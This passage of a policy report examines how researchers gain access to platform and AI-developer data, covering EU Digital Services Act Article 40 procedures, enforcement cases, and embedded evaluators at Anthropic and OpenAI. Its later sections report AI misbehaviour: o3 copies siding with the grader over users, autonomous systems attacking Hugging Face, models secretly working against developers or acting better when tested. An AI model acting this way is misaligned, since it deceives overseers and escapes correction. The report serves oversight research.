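| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |
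| After a refusal | Complaint to a regulator or the Commission | Legal challenge in the regulator's country |

For public data, the platform reviews the applications, so researchers still have to ask the company they want to study. If it turns them down, they can complain, but the Commission won't rule on their case. The Commission uses such complaints to look for systematic violations, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre. Researchers may not be able to sue either. Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that the courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act.

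In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, and its partners asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed posts in each EU country. The lists would rank posts by reach, whereas @FacebooksTop10 had ranked them by engagement. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that the platforms would decide whether to accept the request.

### How a request for non-public data works

Suppose that a team at a Dutch university wants to know how much of what Instagram shows to teenagers is about dieting. Meta has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has the final say. The request would go through these steps:

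1. The team checks whether public data would be enough. It also looks at Meta's data catalogue, a list of available datasets that platforms are supposed to publish. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and the team may request data that it doesn't list.
2. The team applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch regulator or directly to the Irish one.
3. The Dutch regulator can give a first opinion, but the Irish regulator decides. Within 80 working days, or about sixteen weeks, it either sends Meta a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the team why it won't. It can extend this period if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
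4. In the reasoned request, the regulator specifies how Meta must give access. Meta may have to send the team the data, or the team may have to work in a clean room that Meta or a third party runs.
5. Meta has 15 days to ask for changes. The Act allows two grounds: Meta does not have access to the data, or sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Meta must suggest another way to give access, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.
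6. If Meta still disagrees, it can ask for mediation. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and the outcome doesn't bind it.
7. Meta provides the data, and the team publishes its results free of charge.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also request only data they need, study systemic risks and commit to publishing the results.

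Meta could also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, advises that a platform may have to appeal quickly if it thinks a researcher has no right to any data. It adds that the regulator can withdraw access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

On paper, this procedure solves several problems that the partnerships had. Facebook's lawyers decided what the company could give Social Science One, but under the DSA a regulator decides what a company must share. If privacy campaigners criticised a company for sharing data, it could point to a legal order. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, though according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency they may justify a more secure form of access. Companies also shouldn't restrict researchers' software or make them delete data unless the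 regulator has asked for this. Users of the Meta Content Library's clean room have had to accept both conditions.

The data catalogues could prevent misunderstandings like the one over network data in the 2020 election study, but so far they are not good enough. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers therefore have to guess what data a company records and then explain why they need it.

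Companies worry about "fishing expeditions", meaning vague requests without a clear research aim, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Researchers reply that they can't look for risks nobody has identified yet if their requests must be very precise. The companies could do much to resolve this by telling researchers what data exist, so that they can write more precise requests.

Article 40 covers data that a platform holds, so a regulator can't use it to make Meta change people's feeds for an experiment, as Meta did for the election study. The closest substitute would be data from the tests that platforms constantly run on their users to try out new features, which researchers asked for when the Commission was preparing the detailed rules. With these data, outsiders could study the current platform instead of waiting years for a joint experiment, although the company would still have chosen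 what to test.

### No approvals in almost eleven months

The right to non-public data was supposed to take effect on 17 February 2024, and AlgorithmWatch filed a request that day. But the detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), did not come into force until 29 October 2025, twenty months later.

Two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities submitted one of the earliest applications under the new rules. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for non-public data, such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines, and for public posts that were hard to get because of faults in TikTok's API. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a rejection from the Irish regulator on 19 February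 2026 (Goanta and Iamnitchi, *If at first you don't succeed*).

The team had failed five of the seven conditions. It had not proved that its members worked at universities, because the documents were not in English or Irish, the languages the Irish regulator accepts. The regulator also wanted more evidence on data security and independence from commercial interests, a better case for the data and time period requested, and a clearer explanation of what the team would publish.

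Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the request like a grant application, whereas the regulator has to make a legal decision that someone could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also accept that the standard should be high for such sensitive data. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure and the request still failed most of the conditions, so less prepared applicants were likely to struggle too. The Irish regulator published its guidance only in February 2026, months after they had applied.

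Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. In the keynote on 16 September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any application.

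An article from the same month, Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), seems to contradict this. It says AlgorithmWatch is "already using" vetted access to investigate AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says only that the organisation requested the data in October 2025. AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Weller spoke twelve days after Vermeulen and Lemoine's article appeared, so the article was probably describing a pending request.

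The platforms have hardly had a chance to resist so far. Matheson reported after the first rejection that the Irish regulator had never used its power to order a company to share data. Once it does, requests for changes, mediation and appeals could add months. The Irish regulator is also a bottleneck, because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Weller described several rounds of questions before regulators consider approving an application. These rounds are slow, but they should prevent researchers from losing four months because a document is in the wrong language.

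The demands on applicants also favour large, well-funded universities. Researchers must prepare a data management plan, assess the privacy risks, meet international security standards and apply separately for each platform. A small department may find it easier to accept whatever data a company offers.

### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. For Meta, that would have been about $8 billion in 2023. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change, as the shopping platform AliExpress did in June 2025. Some of its commitments covered researchers' access to public data.

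X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, in December 2025. The decision covered its paid blue checkmarks and advertising archive as well as researchers' access to data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviewing applications, set tight quotas on data and blocked independent access, including scraping. It also found that X had too few staff to handle the requests.

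According to the same summary, the decision means platforms can't use high prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping in their terms of service. In the United States, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for breaking such a ban. The EU decision therefore also supports researchers who collect public data themselves rather than apply for it, at least if they meet the conditions of Article 40.

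It is harder to tell whether the fine has changed X's behaviour. In March 2026, a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin showed that X had rejected about three quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok had approved about three quarters (Bruns 2026, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*). Researchers report their own results to the tracker, so it may miss many applications. Some of the rejections probably came before the fine, and X still had until mid-April to submit a plan for fixing the problems.

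Even when platforms approve most applications, researchers may still get poor data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, because their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can dispute these findings, and the Commission can fine them only after a final decision.

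Meta has settled a different part of its case. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta that make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The commitments averted a possible fine, according to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements", 2026).

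The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers. Three days later the Commission announced new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, as part of the proceedings it opened in April 2024, so those proceedings are still running. They also cover researchers' access to data, and that part appears to be open more than thirteen months after the preliminary findings on it. TikTok's case had not led to a decision on researcher access by May 2026 either, when the Commission listed only the AliExpress commitments and the fine against X as results.

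Enforcement is slow for researchers, whose grants often last two or three years. The Commission opened its case against Meta a few months before CrowdTangle closed, and a decision now would come too late for any project that depended on the tool. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for binding deadlines for public data because long delays leave them little time for the research itself. Requests for non-public data already have a binding deadline, at least for the regulator's decision.

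### What changes when ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks and giving researchers access to data. The Irish regulator will handle requests for non-public data. If it takes the full 80 working days, a request submitted in early January won't reach OpenAI until late April.

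For the first time, academics will have a legal route to some of the data behind a leading chatbot. They could ask, for example, how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources, or how often its users click through to a news site. They could also ask how many people use its search to find out how to vote. Outsiders had no comparable figure for Gemini when Google stopped it from answering election questions in 2024.

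The right to public data may be less useful for AI evaluation than for social media research. It covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but most conversations are visible only to the user who had them.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT's search function fits this definition and has 159.1 million users in the EU, but the chatbot can also answer without searching the web. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but doesn't say which functions fall under the new duties.

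Suppose one user asks ChatGPT for the latest election results, and it searches the web. Another user describes feeling depressed, and the model replies without searching. The first conversation is clearly covered, but researchers and OpenAI could argue about the second. Vermeulen and Lemoine of AWO, a technology policy agency in Brussels, point out that Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messaging service. OpenAI could use this precedent to argue that its duties end with search.

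Vermeulen and Lemoine also give the argument for including chat. OpenAI must assess risks from the design of its service and from "related systems", and the chat function may count as one. They add that the design of the underlying model, including its training data, affects the quality of the information people receive. That is a good argument when the same model writes both kinds of answer. But until the Commission or a court settles the question, researchers who want to study ChatGPT's effects on mental health can't be sure of getting the conversations that matter most to them.

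The designation doesn't help with unreleased models. A service falls under Article 40 because of its number of users in the EU, and a model that only OpenAI's staff can use has none. Neither do training checkpoints or models that a developer uses only for its own work. The DSA does require very large services to assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. After a release, researchers might be able to request the data behind that assessment and learn what the company knew beforehand, but too late to influence the decision to launch.

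Capable chatbots with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU also fall outside Article 40. Weller noted that the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for very large AI services. An AI model can pose serious risks before it has many users, so a threshold designed for social media is a poor way to decide which models need outside scrutiny.

### The United States has no such law

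American researchers have no comparable right. The best-known proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which builds on a draft by Persily, the co-founder of Social Science One. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review research projects, platforms would have to provide data for those it approved, and the FTC would enforce the rules. The bill would also protect researchers who collect public data responsibly, which would have helped the NYU team behind Ad Observer. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. A 2022 House bill, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, would have had the FTC vet researchers, but it did not become law either.

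Some American politicians are also hostile to the European law. Digital Watch reports that the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the decision against X and presented it as a secret "censorship ruling". The decision's findings on research access mostly concern eligibility, delays and quotas, which have little to do with what people may post.

Researchers outside the EU can apply for data under Article 40, but they have to study risks within the EU. An American team could therefore request data on how Facebook affected a German election, while it would have to ask Meta for data on a US election.

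## On what terms do AI developers let outsiders study their systems?

AI developers choose case by case which models, records and employees an outsider can see, and they can usually remove confidential details from what the outsider publishes. The terms for professional evaluators improved considerably in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given up most of that power, at least with some evaluators. The terms of academic studies are harder to find out.

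### Two studies of ChatGPT's users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than a million conversations. The work came from OpenAI's economic research team, and David Deming of Harvard was the only one of the seven authors without a post at the company. OpenAI held the data and employed most of the people who chose the questions. Nobody on the team read the chats. Software removed personal details, and language models sorted the messages by topic. To compare occupations, the team linked about 130,000 users to job data in a clean room, which released only totals for groups of at least 100 people.

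In mid-2025 about 73% of messages were unrelated to work, and only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Users were sending around 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% came to about 340 million a week.

The 1.9% may also be too low. The sample left out deleted chats and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and people probably delete chats and opt out more often when the subject is private. The team tested its software against human judgements of donated chats from WildChat. If those chats contain few intimate messages, the test can't show how well the software recognises them. If the true share were 3.8%, software that missed half of these messages would report 1.9%.

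It is unclear whether OpenAI had a formal right to stop the paper, but as the main employer it could presumably have done so. WIRED's December 2025 article *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that Cunningham had left after warning colleagues of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. Cunningham is now on the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

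The MIT Media Lab had a larger role in the second project. OpenAI used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional language, and the MIT team ran a pre-registered trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The team randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. After four weeks, the people who used it most were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot.

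Participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. A group that stayed off chatbots, like the group that stayed off Facebook in the deactivation experiment, would have helped settle this, but the trial had none. Several of the authors worked for OpenAI, and the company helped publish a result that reflects badly on heavy use of its product, which is some evidence against interference. It is unclear who paid for the trial and whether OpenAI could have blocked the paper.

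### An experiment on versions of o3 that outsiders can't get

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) used copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. OpenAI conducted the study jointly with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers and the model learns to get higher scores. Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure whether this turns a model into a "reward-seeker", which does whatever it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is one. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code, and the model starts writing loops that way. It may be seeking the reward, or it may have inferred that the user prefers such loops too.

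In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained each copy of the model on invented documents to teach it that the grader wanted one thing and someone else wanted another. The other party was the user in some tests and OpenAI's leadership in others. Copies from later in the training run sided with the grader more often.

Someone with an account could have tested the released o3, but could not have seen this trend or retrained the earlier copies. OpenAI held the copies and decided who could use them. It is unclear who proposed the question, who paid for the work, and how much say OpenAI had over publication.

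OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its standard contracts with evaluators, who had to submit any research publication for written approval. The contracts treated unreleased models as confidential, including "versions and snapshots" and everything the models produced. Under those terms, OpenAI could have stopped the o3 study. But the excerpts come from contracts for testing models before release, and a joint research project may have had different terms.

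### From approval to redaction

OpenAI said it reviewed evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts did not limit its review to those grounds. The quoted terms also made the agreement confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators regardless of their findings, and some declined payment.

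METR's next project gave companies less control over the text. Between February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

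The companies had other ways to influence the report. Any of them could have left the project without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and then withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

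METR writes that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected both the rules it agreed to and its own judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These concessions are small, and METR stands by its conclusions, but a regulator deciding where to look first would want those comparisons. Gray Swan can publish rankings of released models partly because it doesn't need the developers' cooperation to test them.

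### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Pressure for deeper access grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the website Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving such access to METR. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison is generous to Anthropic because a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination.

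Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). These categories include customer data, legally privileged communications and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

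METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, appeared on 5 November. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, roughly twice the time Wagner spent observing the Meta study. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

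METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason if AI really is accelerating AI research, since publishing the details might help rivals accelerate theirs, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

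The redactions were broader than one would expect from the October announcement. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment. The team started in August, so it may have been working under older terms. If so, outsiders don't yet know how the narrower categories work in practice.

The academics in the Meta study could publish full papers but saw only data that Meta's employees had prepared. METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence, but its readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

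Readers still benefit when an evaluator has seen the full evidence. Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports with some passages removed, and METR reviews the fuller versions. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders could not have made that correction from the public text. By contrast, when Clegg overstated the findings of the Meta study, the academics could point to papers that everyone could read.

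METR's reviews also show how an evaluator can handle evidence it can't publish. In a 2025 review, METR listed three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers and interviews. It tried to mark each place where such evidence had affected its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages the public could not see, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such disclosures at least let readers tell which conclusions rest on public evidence.

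Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not a guide to what an academic could expect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

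### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Unlike METR at Anthropic, each has a defined task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
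- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens this to contract work for the company. That seems right, and it makes Goodfire's work a poor example of outside scrutiny, even if it is useful.

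OpenAI chose important subjects for the assessors to study. A finding that training rewards deception would embarrass the company far more than a chatbot's geography mistake. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo will see unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. But the agreements don't give assessors the employee-like access that Altman had promised, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright.

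The biggest gap is in contact with staff. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee gets in touch, Apollo has to involve the company first, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

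OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims by employees, but it also means that Apollo may have to tell the company what someone said in order to use it.

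OpenAI can ask outsiders to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, though in Apollo's case it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less so for evidence that a risk assessment was wrong.

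Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it has access to at least one such model. If it found that the internal model deceived people and the released ones did not, its public report could cover only the released ones. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. The committee could act on a finding that the public never sees, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

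Transluce can ask for more access during its work, a right that could have helped the academics in the Meta study. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

### Wagner's tests

Wagner's conditions for independent research can also be applied to these arrangements. "Unclear" in the table means that the public descriptions don't include enough information to decide the point.

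| Arrangement | Funding | Raw data | Learning how the system works | Order of work | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta election study | Meta paid most costs | Meta's staff handled it | Staff answered questions but volunteered little | Joint decision, guided by Meta | Yes, after a confidentiality review |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | OpenAI employed most authors | Software processed it; nobody read the chats | Most authors were staff | Unclear | Unclear |
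| MIT trial of ChatGPT | Unclear | MIT ran the trial; OpenAI analysed its own logs | Some authors were staff | Unclear | Unclear |
| Study of o3 | Unclear | Unreleased training copies | Joint work with staff | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic | No payment; free use of models | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share | Unclear | No veto; redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Copies and records from one training run | Unclear | METR sets priorities within the run | Redactions and possible delays |
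| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data and records | Approved staff; OpenAI must confirm what they say | Two stages set in advance | Redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | Unclear | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

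The evaluators are most independent of developers in their funding. METR relies on donations and refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, which they could withdraw. In August 2026 METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months, over three times what Meta reportedly spent on the election study. Few university departments could raise that much, so an academic team will probably find it harder to refuse a developer's support.

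Access to raw data is the other clear improvement, since METR and Apollo can examine some of the underlying records themselves. The order in which studies are completed gets the least attention in the public documents, although it mattered in the Meta study. If OpenAI's assessors finish their reassuring reports first, the public may hear little about the other reports.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

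Evaluators learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

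All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

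Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. An employee can do real harm by carelessly passing on confidential information, even to a trustworthy evaluator, and a company that gives outsiders access has to enforce some rules. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the same information. But whoever is right, other employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong will find it safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

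In the Meta study, the academics missed useful network data because nobody volunteered that it existed. Evaluators at an AI company face the same problem on a larger scale. If five of a company's 500 researchers know about a flaw in its monitoring, an evaluator who interviews 15 at random has only about a 14% chance of meeting one of the five. If everyone feels free to approach the evaluator, the evaluator can learn of the flaw as long as one of the five comes forward.

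OpenAI's new rules could help approved employees, who will know that the conversation is allowed. They do much less for an unapproved employee who has noticed something and wants to mention it quietly. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions for the new assessments unacceptable. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues is more promising, although outsiders don't yet know how it will work when the information is embarrassing.

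### How AI developers differ from platforms

Anyone can test a released AI model, unlike Facebook's feed, so a developer that shuts out one team can't stop others from checking its claims about the product. But these tests have limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

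Researchers can also run experiments without changing a service that millions of people use. Meta refused proposals that needed new engineering, but a team with a copy of a model can retrain it in many ways, as Højmark and colleagues did. Retraining still requires computing power and the developer's permission.

Privacy is a weaker objection to testing a model than to sharing Facebook data, because a safety test mostly consists of the evaluator's own prompts and the model's answers, which contain little personal information. Researchers who want usage logs, however, will face the same privacy arguments that Social Science One did, and those arguments will be at least as well founded.

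To justify withholding models and training records, developers have to rely on trade secrets and security rather than user privacy. These objections can be harder to work around. Facebook could protect its users by adding noise to its data because researchers mostly wanted totals over many people. If the secret is how much computing power a company used to train a model, the total itself is sensitive, and enough noise to hide it would make the figure useless.

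Developers also replace models faster than most studies can be published. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the study of its training came out fifteen months later. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by early December Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027, not counting any time for redactions and delays. An evaluator who publishes after a year may describe a product that few people still use, as happened with the Instagram experiment.

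A developer can store an old model and run it again, but nobody can restore the Facebook of 2020 with its users and their posts. If OpenAI keeps the copies of o3 and gives another team access to them, that team could repeat the reward-seeking experiment years from now and find out whether the result holds.

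## What should academics ask for before they work with an AI developer?

Academics should ask for a written agreement on which data they will get and when, how they can check it, and what the developer may remove from their papers. The right to publish without the developer's approval matters most, because otherwise readers can't tell whether they are seeing all the results. The other terms are more negotiable if the study's main result doesn't depend on them.

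### An invented study of chatbots and beliefs

In this invented example, a university team wants to know whether long-term use of a chatbot changes people's beliefs. It recruits 6,000 adults who rarely use chatbots and gives a random half a free subscription for a year. Before and after that year, it asks everyone the same questions, such as whether vaccines are safe and how much they trust newspapers. The developer provides the subscriptions and, with participants' consent, gives the team records of their conversations.

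The team could buy the subscriptions itself. At $20 a month, 3,000 of them would cost $720,000 for the year. The team would learn whether the chatbot changed people's beliefs, but not which conversations did so. The developer's help is therefore still worth having, but this alternative puts the team in a better position to negotiate.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues advise academics to ask whether a company will get a "first peek" at the results and could then withdraw. In this study the team can prevent that by keeping the survey answers to itself, because the developer can't work out the result from the conversations alone. The team should also ask whether the developer has already studied the question internally.

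### Complete data, on time

Social Science One's dataset arrived late and with less detail than promised, so academics should ask for an agreement that lists every variable and sets a delivery date. The developer would send a small test file before the first survey and the full records within 60 days of the last one. It would also pay a deposit to a foundation to cover the team's salaries during any delay. A large developer can easily afford to lose a deposit, so the money would do more to protect the researchers than to speed up delivery. The developer's lawyers will probably want an exception for privacy law. A neutral person should decide when that exception applies, because otherwise the developer could use it to put off delivery.

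The team also needs its own check that nobody is missing from the records, as half of American users were from the Facebook dataset. It could ask 300 randomly chosen subscribers to install a program that records their chats, and then look for those people in the developer's files. If the developer had left out 1% of subscribers, the chance of catching at least one of them would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

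The recording costs money, though, and people may type more carefully when they know about it.

The team should ask the developer to list the data it holds, including data it doesn't want to share. This would prevent confusion like that over network data in the 2020 election study. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026), written for its pilot with the Center for Open Science, is a similar list. It describes each variable, records corrections and lets researchers request data that it doesn't list. If Meta can't provide something, it "may suggest alternative data". The team should ask for the same promise, but with "must" instead of "may". The guide lists only data that Meta has already agreed to share. If an AI developer says that a fuller list would reveal trade secrets, a neutral expert could read the full list and answer the team's questions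 about it.

### A record of what changed

A developer may change its chatbot during the study, as Meta changed Facebook's feed with its break-glass measures. The team should ask for a dated log of changes to the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters and its memory of earlier chats. The developer probably keeps such a log anyway. The log might contain hundreds of entries, most of them irrelevant, so the team should also send the chatbot the same 200 questions every day from an ordinary account. If the answers about vaccines changed on 3 March, the team would know to check the log entries from around that date.

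The developer could instead keep one version of the model running for all participants. That would make the results easier to interpret, but by the end of the year they would apply to a product that nobody else was using.

Other researchers will need access after the study so they can check it. Meta's closure of CrowdTangle left many older papers hard to check. The team could ask the developer to keep the records and model versions for five years and let approved researchers use them. In the Instagram pilot, Meta offers other academics up to six months' access within three years of publication, but Center for Open Science documents limit this to reproducing the published results. That would catch calculation errors but wouldn't let a sceptic test whether the result depends on how the team sorted the conversations. Longer storage also increases the risk to privacy, since people tell chatbots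 private things and any archive can leak.

### Control over publication

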